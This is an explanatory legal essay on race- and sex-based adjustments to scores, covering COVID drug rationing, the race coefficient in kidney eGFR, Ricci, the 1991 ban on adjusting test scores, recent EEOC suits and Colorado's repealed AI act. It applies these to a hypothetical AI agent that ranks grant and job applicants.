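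Critics objected that two equally ill people got different scores. *Minnesota Government*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that a rich non-white patient would rank above a poor white one of the same age and health. America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, argued that skin colour was not a medical condition like heart disease. Being male is not a medical condition either, but the group did not object to Utah's extra point for men, The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reported.

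No court ruled on either score. Minnesota removed race on 12 January 2022, the day America First Legal threatened to sue. State leaders had already been planning changes because supplies were low, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022). The new score still gave race some indirect weight because it counted chronic diseases that are more common in some groups. Utah removed race and sex on 21 January, and its spokesman cited legal concerns about both.

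### Why the New York suits failed

In December 2021, New York State told doctors, without using a points system, that non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity "should be considered a risk factor" when they prioritised patients for new COVID-19 drugs. The state cited "longstanding systemic health and social inequities", so it treated race as both a predictor of medical risk and a proxy for disadvantage.

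Three white New Yorkers brought two suits and lost both for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered an injury or is about to. None of them had caught COVID-19 during the shortage. In *Roberts v. Bassett* (2022), the Second Circuit listed nine things that would all have to happen before the guidance could hurt them, including testing positive during a shortage, developing mild to moderate symptoms and seeking treatment in time. Their provider would then have to follow the guidance and refuse or delay the drug because of their race. One plaintiff also claimed emotional harm because his race did not make him automatically eligible. The court attributed that to the Food and Drug Administration's criteria.

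In *Roberts v. Bassett*, the trial court (Garaufis, 2022) had also doubted that the guidance treated anyone unequally. The state had reserved no pills for any group and set no fixed number of points, and independent doctors assessed their own patients without ranking them against one another. An agent told to "consider race as one factor" differs because it ranks all 400 applicants against one another. Its applicants are also more like Vitolo, who had a pending application and did not need to show that he would have won without the preference. In the grant table, the group A applicant who scored 70 loses with or without the bonus but could still ask a court to stop it.

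The Supreme Court declined to hear the New York case the day after it decided SFFA. Alito (2023), in *Roberts v. McDonald*, agreed with that decision because the shortage was over, but wrote that governments may not use race as a "convenient or rough proxy" for another trait. He saw a "very strong case for prompt review" if a government rationed treatment by race again. Only Justice Clarence Thomas joined the statement, which isn't binding. If Alito is right, better statistics would not have made the race points lawful, because his objection is to judging individuals by a group average, even an accurate one.

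### The kidney formula

Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to calculate a patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. Studies had found higher average creatinine in people who identified as Black, so two common formulas multiplied Black patients' eGFR by 1.159 or 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026).

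An adult on the US transplant list starts to earn waiting time when their estimated kidney function (eGFR) falls to 20 or below, or when they begin regular dialysis. Suppose two patients, one of them Black, both have an unadjusted eGFR of 18. The patient who isn't Black qualifies. The first formula raises the Black patient's eGFR to about 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so that patient doesn't qualify on eGFR until the unadjusted value falls to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159), or 16.5 under the other formula. In effect, the multiplier gave Black patients a lower cut-off, though the official threshold was the same for everyone.

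Dexter Welch's records, described in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, a ruling published by FindLaw, show how much waiting time the coefficient could take from a patient. In September 2011 a test gave him a value of 19 without the coefficient and 23 with it. His waiting time did not begin until he started dialysis in April 2018, 2,417 days later. Patients earn 1/365 of a point per day, so he lost 6.62 points in a system that ranks candidates mainly by waiting time.

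The coefficient used race as a predictor, as Utah's points did, but it worked against Black patients. One explanation for their higher creatinine was that Black people have more muscle, a claim the court called "now-debunked science". Even if the claim had been true on average, the coefficient would have been wrong for many individual patients. An AI triage agent might apply a similar adjustment without being told to, and nobody could find it by reading a formula.

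### Giving the time back

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs the national transplant network (OPTN) under a federal contract, barred race-adjusted eGFR values in July 2022. The ban helped future patients but did not restore waiting time already lost. From 5 January 2023, the network required hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates disadvantaged by the old calculation, as described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The hospital had to document that the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or below without it.

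Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues studied the results in 181,314 candidates. HCPLive reports that 21,119 people regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then declined slowly, while the researchers found no significant change for other candidates. Some of those others may still have lost a place, because a kidney can go to only one person, but any loss was spread over a much larger group.

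At one transplant centre, 109 of the 274 Black patients eligible for a correction received one, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Another 104 could not because they lacked the necessary laboratory results, and nine had died. People who saw a doctor late are probably less likely to have early test results, so a remedy that depends on records can miss some of those who needed help most.

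The correction appears compatible with a newer federal rule. In a regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare said that transplant decisions should rest on "objective and measurable medical criteria", not race, according to The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet. Backdating depends on a laboratory value, and race matters only because the old formula applied the multiplier to Black patients alone.

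### The lawsuits over the coefficient

Welch sued UNOS and Vanderbilt University Medical Center under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal financial assistance. In 2025 the judge dismissed the Title VI claim against UNOS because the government was buying its services, not subsidising it. The claim against Vanderbilt could go to a jury.

Vanderbilt argued that the coefficient had been the national standard of care and that its laboratory reports showed both values for every patient. The judge replied that the hospital had knowingly applied a multiplier because of race, which a jury could find to be intentional discrimination. There was also evidence that Vanderbilt knew of the problem and responded slowly. It stopped reporting the adjusted value in July 2020, and an executive linked the change to removing "sources of racism". Staff then drafted a message to patients that didn't mention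 race, and Welch learned about his lost time only in December 2023. Welch still has to prove that the coefficient caused his injury. Vanderbilt argued that his expert had shown only that he might have received more kidney offers without it, but the judge found enough of a dispute to leave the question to a jury.

In another case, a federal judge in Georgia let a veteran's Title VI claim against UNOS proceed in February 2026, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. This does not necessarily conflict with the Tennessee ruling, because Welch's claim also survived at that stage and failed only after the judge examined the funding evidence. The Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles judge was considering that same month whether a similar suit could proceed as a class action for thousands of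 patients.

A developer who finds a group-based error in an agent should therefore fix the next version, identify the people the error harmed, and tell them promptly.

### What the five points are for

Assuming again that the groups are racial, a city could give any of three reasons for adding five points to group B's scores. The first is that group B applicants tend to understate their need by five points. This uses race as a predictor, and the added points overrate everyone in group B who described their need accurately. Asking all applicants for the missing information would be fairer and much easier to defend.

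The city might instead argue that group B has had fewer opportunities. It would then be using race as a stand-in for disadvantage, and *Vitolo* is the closest precedent against doing so. The bonus would go to prosperous members of group B and miss poor members of group A.

A remedy, by contrast, corrects the effects of specific discrimination. Suppose the applicants in the grant table applied last year, and the city discovers that its model multiplied every group B score by 0.94. The group B applicant who scored 74 would have dropped to about 69.6 and lost the last grant to the group A applicant who scored 70. No other result would have changed. The city can rescore the files without the multiplier and pay the one person who should have won. Adding five points to every group B score would also give grants to the applicants who scored 71 and 69, who would have lost even without the multiplier.

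This kind of correction meets the conditions in *Vitolo* much better than a general bonus. The city can point to a specific wrong it committed and identify the victim from its records. If the multiplier was an accident, proving intentional discrimination could still be difficult. But the city can avoid relying on race by offering to rescore anyone whose score the faulty model changed.

### Grants and contracts since 2023

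Courts have since applied similar reasoning to permanent programmes. The Small Business Administration also used its racial presumption to decide which firms could compete for reserved federal contracts. In *Ultima Services Corp. v. Department of Agriculture* (2023), a federal judge in Tennessee barred this use of the presumption, and the agency began asking applicants to describe their own experience of disadvantage. In *Nuziard v. Minority Business Development Agency* (2024), a federal judge in Texas barred the agency from using race to decide which business owners to help.

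The largest change came in transport. The Disadvantaged Business Enterprise programme steers a share of federally funded road, transit and airport work to small firms owned by disadvantaged people, and its rules used to presume that women and members of certain racial groups qualified. In *Mid-America Milling Company v. Department of Transportation* (2024), a federal judge in Kentucky barred the department from using that presumption on contracts the two plaintiff companies bid on. The department dropped it nationwide through an interim rule in October 2025. Owners of any race or sex must now show how they personally have been disadvantaged.

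An agent could read these accounts, but it might reintroduce the presumption by treating members of some groups as more credible than others. Officials could check for this with a paired test.

Federal law also limits how private funders award grants by race. The Fearless Fund, an Atlanta venture capital firm, ran a contest that offered $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. In *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit ruled two to one that the contest probably violated Section 1981, which prohibits race discrimination in making contracts. The fund had described the contest rules as a contract, and entrants gave it rights such as permission to use their names and images. The fund argued that choosing whom to support was a form of free speech, but the majority said the First Amendment did not protect a refusal to contract with people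 of other races. The parties settled later that year and the fund closed the contest, so the Supreme Court never considered the case.

A private foundation that uses the grant agent should therefore check whether its application form makes applicants accept terms in return for a chance at the money. If it does, a racial bonus may violate Section 1981. That statute doesn't cover sex, so it would not prevent the foundation from giving the five points to women.

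## The New Haven firefighters' exam and the ban on adjusting test scores

A private foundation may be free to give women five extra points for a grant, but an employer that does the same for a job interview is subject to Title VII. That law covers sex as well as race and contains a rule about test scores that the laws on grants lack. Suppose the city now uses its agent to fill jobs, and the same 400 people apply with the same scores for 100 interviews. The main precedent on changing a selection after seeing its racial results is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

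### An exam the city threw away

In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city's contract with the firefighters' union set the written test at 60% of the score and the oral test at 40%. The city charter required each vacancy to go to one of the top three scorers on the list. This made ten people eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts and nine eligible for the seven vacant captain posts.

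| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | In line for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 10 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | 7 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 2 |

The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to write the exams. The consultants interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when they analysed what the jobs involved. Two thirds of the oral examiners were from minority groups.

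City officials saw the results and feared a disparate impact suit. Some firefighters threatened to bring one if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. After five public meetings the civil service board split 2–2, so the results did not count. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued the city.

The lower courts sided with the city because everyone had taken the same test and nobody had been promoted. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", and that this was a decision based on race despite the city's good intentions.

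### A strong basis in evidence

Kennedy still had to reconcile two prohibitions, because discarding the results was disparate treatment and using them might have violated the disparate impact rule. The firefighters argued that an employer may never intentionally discriminate to avoid a disparate impact, or at least may do so only when it is actually violating the disparate impact rule. The city argued that a good-faith fear of liability was enough.

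Kennedy rejected both positions. If employers had to be certain, he reasoned, they would hardly ever correct a bad test voluntarily. If good faith were enough, they would drop tests at the first sign of a racial gap, which would amount to a quota. He instead required the employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act, a standard he borrowed from *Croson*, the case on city contracts.

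Minority pass rates on New Haven's exams were between 34 and 59 percent of the white rate, far below the four-fifths rule of thumb. But a disparity is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it was turning down an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The city suggested three alternatives.

- Weighting the written and oral parts 30/70 would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. The Court saw no evidence that these weights would have identified good officers equally well.
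- "Banding", or rounding scores and treating everyone with the same whole number as tied, would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court held that adopting it afterwards for that purpose would have been unlawful in itself.
- An assessment centre, where candidates act out realistic situations, might have produced a smaller gap. The only support was a few remarks by a competitor of the exam's designer, who had not studied the exam closely.

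The city had also never asked for the technical report on the exams that its contract provided for. An employer that screens applicants with an AI agent could easily make the same mistake. If the agent selected 30% of group A and 20% of group B for interviews, the employer would have good reason to examine the agent closely, but it would still need evidence about whether the scores predict job performance.

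Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent is most persuasive about the exam. New Haven had taken the 60/40 split between written and oral scores from a union contract two decades old, without asking what makes a good fire officer. Nearby Bridgeport had shifted weight to its oral exam, and minority firefighters there held a third of the lieutenant and captain posts. These are good reasons to write a different exam next time. They justify cancelling an exam that people had already passed only if it was bad enough, and the majority and the dissent also disagreed about how bad it was. Ginsburg predicted that the ruling would not have "staying power", but it is still the law.

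### Before the results and after

The majority left employers much more freedom to adjust a test before giving it than after. Kennedy wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. New Haven could have chosen the 30/70 weights at the outset if it thought they better reflected the job's demands, but switching to them once it knew the scores "could well have violated" the ban on altering scores by race.

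The majority objected partly because candidates had prepared in reliance on the exam. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had spent more than $1,000 buying study materials and paying a neighbour to record them, and studied 8 to 13 hours a day. Someone who uploads a CV has spent much less time and money, so this argument is weaker when an agent screens applicants. The majority also objected that the city acted because of the candidates' race, and that objection applies fully to an agent.

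Software also makes it harder to separate designing a test from reacting to its results. An employer can run ten versions of a prompt on this year's applicants in an afternoon and keep the one with the best racial balance. The employer has then chosen among known results, as New Haven did, even if it calls the process design. It would be safer to compare prompts on old or invented applications and settle on one before the real applications arrive.

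Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, doubted that employers could lawfully consider race even at the design stage. He wrote that if an employer builds its hiring process to reach a racial quota, the discrimination still happens, "just one step up the chain". Scholars still argue over how far that objection applies when developers use race to build a model.

### The 1991 ban

In the 1980s, state employment offices reported job seekers' scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, so two people with the same reported score could have answered quite different numbers of questions correctly. Congress banned this practice, known as race norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), an employer choosing people for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores on "employment related tests", set different cut-offs, or otherwise change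 the results based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Suppose the agent sets all 400 applicants a written exercise and marks it. The employer uses different cut-off scores, interviewing anyone in group A with at least 74 points and anyone in group B with at least 69. As with the grants, the group A applicants who scored 73 and 72 lose out to the group B applicants who scored 71 and 69. A five-point bonus for group B would have the same result and would count as adjusting the scores.

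Race norming would have a much larger effect here. It would give interviews to the top quarter of each group, or 50 of its 200 applicants. In group A, 57 people scored 76 or more, so seven of them would lose their interviews. In group B, only 43 applicants scored above 65, so seven interviews would go to people who scored 65 or less. The two groups' cut-offs would be at least 11 points apart, though every applicant invited would be in the top 25% of their group.

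The employer may lower the cut-off score for everyone. A single cut-off of 69 adds the applicants who scored 71, 70 and 69 and removes nobody, for a total of 103 interviews. Three more interviews cost little, but three more grants would need more money. After *Ricci*, the employer should choose the cut-off before it sees how each group scored.

The ban on adjusting test scores has a partial exception for sex in physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit held that an employer may set different standards for men and women if the standards demand the same level of fitness. The case concerned an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. The court relied on physiological differences between the sexes, so its reasoning does not help an employer whose agent scores CVs.

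### Is an agent's ranking a test?

Title VII does not define "employment related tests". An agent that sets an exercise, or asks everyone the same questions and marks the answers, is almost certainly giving such a test. New Haven's oral exam worked in much the same way, with assessors scoring candidates' answers against a checklist.

A ranking drawn only from CVs is harder to classify. Two neighbouring provisions that Congress added in the same Act refer to any "employment practice", while the ban refers only to "tests", which suggests that some ways of selecting people fall outside it. But an agent that scores every CV from 0 to 100 for job skills is measuring applicants on a common scale, as a test does. If the ban covered only exams, an employer could avoid it by having the agent infer the same skills from a CV. The broader reading is therefore more sensible for scored rankings, though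 an employer would still have a respectable argument against it from the text.

Most employers would gain little by winning that argument. A neighbouring provision makes it unlawful for race, sex or another listed attribute to be "a motivating factor" in any employment practice, even if other factors also played a part. That covers a bonus on a CV score whether or not the score is a test. Whether it is a test matters mainly to an employer with a voluntary affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court has allowed such plans despite Title VII's general prohibition, but the ban on adjusting scores contains no exception for them. Another section of the 1991 Act preserves affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law", but it does not settle whether altering a score can ever be lawful.

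### Weber and Johnson

The exception for voluntary plans comes from two cases that predate the 1991 Act. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), an aluminium company and a union had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Fewer than 2% of the skilled craft workers at the company's Louisiana plant were Black, compared with 39% of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white worker, had more seniority than some of the Black trainees and sued when he didn't get a place.

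The Court upheld the plan. Title VII says that nothing in it shall "require" an employer to give preferences because of a racial imbalance, and the majority inferred that Congress had left employers free to give them voluntarily. The word "require" is weak support for that inference. Another provision expressly prohibits race discrimination in admission to training programmes, and the dissenters thought it made the plan illegal.

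*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) is closer to the interview example because it involved a two-point difference in interview scores. A California county agency needed a road dispatcher and had seven qualified candidates. Paul Johnson scored 75 in his interview and Diane Joyce scored 73. The agency promoted Joyce, partly because none of its 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. It counted sex as one factor in its choice but did not change either score. The Court also approved this.

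Under the two cases, as Davis (2024) summarizes them in *DEI Hard*, a plan must address a "manifest" imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, must not trammel other workers' rights, and must have an end point. No white worker lost a job under the Louisiana plan, which was due to stop once the Black share of craft workers matched the Black share of the local workforce. Johnson kept his job and could apply for later promotions.

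An employer could try to fit its agent into this framework by leaving the scores alone and choosing among the qualified applicants under a written plan. A city would also have to satisfy the Constitution, which would not let it prefer people by race just because its workforce was imbalanced. No one raised the constitutional issue in *Johnson*.

### The EEOC withdraws its guidelines

From 1979 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had guidelines on how to write such a plan. Employers that followed them in good faith could cite them as a defence if sued. The commission voted to rescind the guidelines on 29 June 2026. In its press release, the EEOC (2026) argued that they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court rulings.

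The rescission had a limited effect on employers. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, notes that the commission could not find a single court decision in which the guidelines had protected anyone. Actions taken before the rescission keep whatever protection they had. Federal contractors still have separate duties towards disabled people and veterans.

The commission left it to the Justice Department to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law. In a June 2026 opinion that dealt mainly with disparate impact, the department had already called the rulings "fatally undercut" by later cases, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). But as the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out, only the Supreme Court can overturn its own decisions, so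 lower courts must keep applying both cases until it does.

The Court may well do so. SFFA concerned a different law, but its reasoning that every preference in a zero-sum process harms someone else applies equally to jobs and university places. An employer that adopts a plan today relies on two precedents that the current justices would probably not have set.

A Minnesota case could test them. In January 2026 the Justice Department sued the state over its affirmative action policy for civil service jobs. In September the department asked to narrow the suit to the claim that the policy violates Title VII on its face, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026). Both sides could then avoid much of the argument about particular hiring decisions. A three-judge panel is hearing the case, and Title VII allows its decision to be appealed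 directly to the Supreme Court.

### Who can sue, and over how little

Two recent Supreme Court rulings make it easier for the group A applicants to challenge a preference. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth services department, which gave a lesbian colleague the promotion Ames wanted, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. Because Ames belonged to a majority group, the Sixth Circuit required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that extra requirement. Title VII protects individuals, so the burden of proof is the same for everyone. Ames still had to prove that the department acted because of her sexual orientation.

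*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) reduced the harm a worker must show. Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, alleged that her department had transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday schedule and an unmarked take-home car. Some courts had dismissed claims like hers unless the harm was significant. The Supreme Court required only "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment.

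*Muldrow* was about a transfer, but under its reasoning an employer cannot easily dismiss a lost interview as trivial just because the applicant might not have got the job. The group A applicants who scored 73 and 72 would have strong claims. The one who scored 75 got an interview despite the bonus and would struggle to show any harm. The one who scored 70 would not have got an interview even without the bonus. That applicant might still prove that race or sex was a motivating factor, but if the employer shows it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the applicant.

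### The government's recent suits

In its best-known suit of this kind, the EEOC sued The New York Times in May 2026 on behalf of a white male editor who had wanted to become deputy real estate editor. The EEOC (2026) alleges that he had extensive experience of property journalism, that none of the candidates who reached the final panel interviews was a white man, and that the woman who got the job had little or no such experience. It also cites the newspaper's published goals for having more women and non-white people in leadership. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, called it the agency's first race and sex bias case for a white man in at least ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Chair Trumpets NYT White Male Bias Case as a 10-Year First* (2026).

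The Times denies that race or sex played a part. *New York Times accuses agency of political retaliation in countersuit* (Olson, 2026) reports the newspaper's response that it also passed over several candidates of colour who had more property experience than the editor, and that an eight-month investigation had found no evidence that anyone considered the successful candidate's race or sex. The newspaper has countersued, claiming that the agency was punishing it for critical coverage. The editor has joined the case and relies on *Ames*, according to Law360's *White Editor Leans On Ames In EEOC's New York Times Suit*. Even with *Ames*, he still has to connect a general goal to one decision. If an employer wrote a similar goal into its agent's instructions, those instructions would provide that connection.

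The EEOC is investigating Nike over policies that allegedly disadvantaged white employees. In November 2026 it sued Sponsors for Educational Opportunity, a non-profit organisation, for documents about a law firm internship programme (Ward, 2026, *EEOC sues for documents from law firm internship program*). A federal judge dismissed a Justice Department suit over a Minneapolis schools policy of laying off white teachers before Black ones, but expressed "grave doubts" about the policy's legality (The New York Sun, *Federal Judge Dismisses Case Against Minneapolis Public Schools*).

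This shift in priorities may leave other workers with less help. According to EEOC staff and employment lawyers interviewed for *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims* (Covert, 2026), investigators now close many ordinary complaints quickly to make time for the cases Lucas wants. One Pennsylvania care worker, who had reported racist abuse by a colleague, received a letter closing her case five days after an investigator took it up. She can still sue, but without the evidence an investigation might have gathered.

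### An agent that picks interviewees

A fixed bonus for race or sex is unlawful in almost every case. If the agent's score counts as a test, the 1991 ban on adjusting scores applies. Otherwise, the motivating factor rule does. The employer can't justify the bonus by pointing to a disparity alone, because *Ricci* requires much stronger evidence, and Kennedy treated rescoring by race as prohibited anyway.

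*Separate cut-offs* are no more likely to be lawful. Reserving 50 interviews for each group might avoid the wording about cut-off scores if the agent ranks only CVs, but it still classifies applicants by race or sex and denies some of them an interview. An employer could argue that an interview is only a chance at a job, but the Times case suggests that the EEOC would reject that argument.

A *tie-breaker* doesn't change any scores, so the 1991 ban probably doesn't cover it. It is the variant most like *Johnson*, and an employer with a valid plan could defend it as long as that case remains good law. Without a plan, the violation would be unusually easy to prove. The employer can interview both people instead of using a tie-breaker.

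The *correction made while building the model* has the best legal prospects, because *Ricci* protects efforts to design a fair test in advance. The employer should make the correction before scoring the real applicants, and should be able to show that it improves how well the scores predict job performance. If the employer retrains the model after seeing this year's ranking and reranks the same people, it is doing roughly what New Haven's officials did, with the added problem that it replaces the results, whereas they only discarded theirs.

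Suppose, finally, that the agent has already ranked all 400 applicants when paired tests reveal a *preference nobody asked for*, with group A getting about five points more than group B for identical CVs. The employer's position differs from New Haven's in *Ricci*, even though some group A applicants would lose their interviews if it dropped the ranking. New Haven had only a gap in the results, while this employer has direct evidence that race or sex changed individual scores. It would be dropping the ranking because the measurement was faulty, and that reason would apply whichever group had benefited. It should repair the agent, repeat the paired tests and rescore everyone. Adding five points to group B's scores would be quicker, but that would adjust scores by group, and it would be wrong for every applicant whose CV the agent had misjudged by more or less than five points.

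## Colorado's AI law and the dispute over correcting bias

An employer that finds its AI agent underrating a group should fix it, but no federal statute expressly requires employers to check for the problem. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law with such a requirement. Senate Bill 24-205 required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in hiring, lending, housing and other fields. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law in April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that a duty to prevent unequal results pushes companies into treating people unequally. Colorado repealed the law the next month, before it had taken effect, but the same argument could still affect anyone who uses data on race to correct a model.

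### What the 2024 law required

The law applied to "high-risk" systems, which make consequential decisions about people or are a substantial factor in them. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what discrimination its intended uses might cause. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the state attorney general, according to HR Dive.

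The statute, as quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" caused by an AI system, to the disadvantage of a group defined by race, age, disability or another listed characteristic. This covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Because the definition included the word "unlawful", a gap in results between groups did not by itself count as algorithmic discrimination. But the duty was to guard against the risk of discrimination, so an employer would have had to judge whether a gap might be unlawful before any court ruled on it.

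The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024) included exceptions to the definition. One covered systems that a company used solely to test itself for discrimination and to mitigate or prevent it. Another covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could have relied on the second exception for an agent that found people in group B and invited them to apply. Read literally, the exception would not have covered giving five bonus points to people who had already applied, because that doesn't expand the pool.

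Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations. In May 2025 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other Colorado politicians asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, according to xAI's complaint (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on amendments and settled for a start date of 30 June 2026.

### Does the law compel discrimination, or authorise it?

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It claimed that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, burdened trade between states, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined on 24 April and argued only equal protection. Its press release (Justice Department, 2026) objected both to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to the exception for diversity.

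The government argued that the duty compelled discrimination because a deployer had to monitor its system's results and correct any that might be unlawful. Results nearly always differ between groups, so, on this argument, a company afraid of liability would adjust the system until the differences disappeared. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the complaint's prediction that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

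The interview example shows why a company might do this. Group B would need 45 of the 100 interviews, instead of 40, to satisfy the four-fifths rule of thumb. The company could need months to find out why the agent scores group B lower, but in an afternoon it could add a bonus large enough to shift five interviews to group B.

But the bonus would also have broken the Colorado law, which prohibited unlawful differential treatment as well as unlawful impact. The employer could have complied by dropping a criterion unrelated to the job or by showing that its ranking was justified, so "compels" is too strong. The law would have given some companies an incentive to discriminate, as any rule against disparate impact can, and the government's complaint is more convincing as a description of that incentive.

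The government also argued that the diversity exception authorised discrimination, which overstates its effect, because a state can't permit what federal civil rights law prohibits. An employer that hid its job advertisements from group A could have escaped the Colorado law and still violated Title VII. But the exception did withhold protection under state law. Someone whom an outreach system passed over because of race might have had no claim under the Colorado law if the company's sole aim was diversity, while someone passed over for another reason connected with race could have had one.

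Colorado would have struggled to justify that difference if a court had applied strict scrutiny. After SFFA, neither diversity nor discrimination by society at large would likely be enough. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that the federal government also cited, in its complaint, a lack of evidence that Colorado or AI companies had intentionally discriminated in the past. Colorado could have replied that the exception named no race and that a company can widen a pool without excluding anyone, for example by advertising in more places. The argument against the exception is the stronger of the government's two legal arguments, but winning it might have changed little, because a court could have struck down the exception and left the duty of care in place.

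### The halt to enforcement

No court has ruled on either argument. Weiser agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department intervened, and a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, ordered the pause on 27 April. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides whether to block the law. xAI must ask for that decision within 28 days of the state adopting final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

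Polis signed such a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the order prevents the state from enforcing it immediately. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI has until 28 January to file its motion, and the judge will then need time to decide. Cooper and colleagues describe the pause as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. The order contains no such limit, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports a general halt to enforcement.

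The case was still open in mid-November 2026. xAI had not filed its motion, and the only activity on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. The company may have to rewrite its complaint, because the duty of care it challenged no longer exists. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal from July 2026 against state AI laws still named the repealed statute.

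### What Colorado and California require from January 2027

The new Colorado law requires much less of companies. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. It now mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them respond. California's rules on the same subject, issued under its consumer privacy law, take effect on the same day. The table follows the comparison in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

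| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including non-profits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| How much the software must do | Affect the outcome by making, guiding or assisting the decision, in more than a trivial way | Make the decision without a person who understands the output, reviews it and can change the result |
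| Fields | Lending, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance, essential government services and public benefits | Lending, housing, education, employment, health care |
| Notice beforehand | A clear notice that the organisation uses such a system | A detailed notice, including what data the system uses and what happens if someone opts out |
| Information afterwards | After an adverse decision, a plain explanation of the system's role | On request, how the system processed the person's data and what it produced |
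| Ways to respond | Correct factual errors; human review | Opt out beforehand or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions |

Colorado's law is broader than California's mainly because it still applies when a person makes the final decision. If the agent ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads the top 120 files before choosing 100 to interview, the agent has still influenced who got an interview. California's rules might not cover the system in that case if the manager understands the scores, considers other information and has authority to depart from the ranking.

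The details of Colorado's law depend on rules from Attorney General Weiser's office. The August draft defined when a system "materially influences" a decision and what counts as "meaningful human review", according to Byte Back (2026). The rules were still an interim draft when the office held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this would not bind future enforcement.

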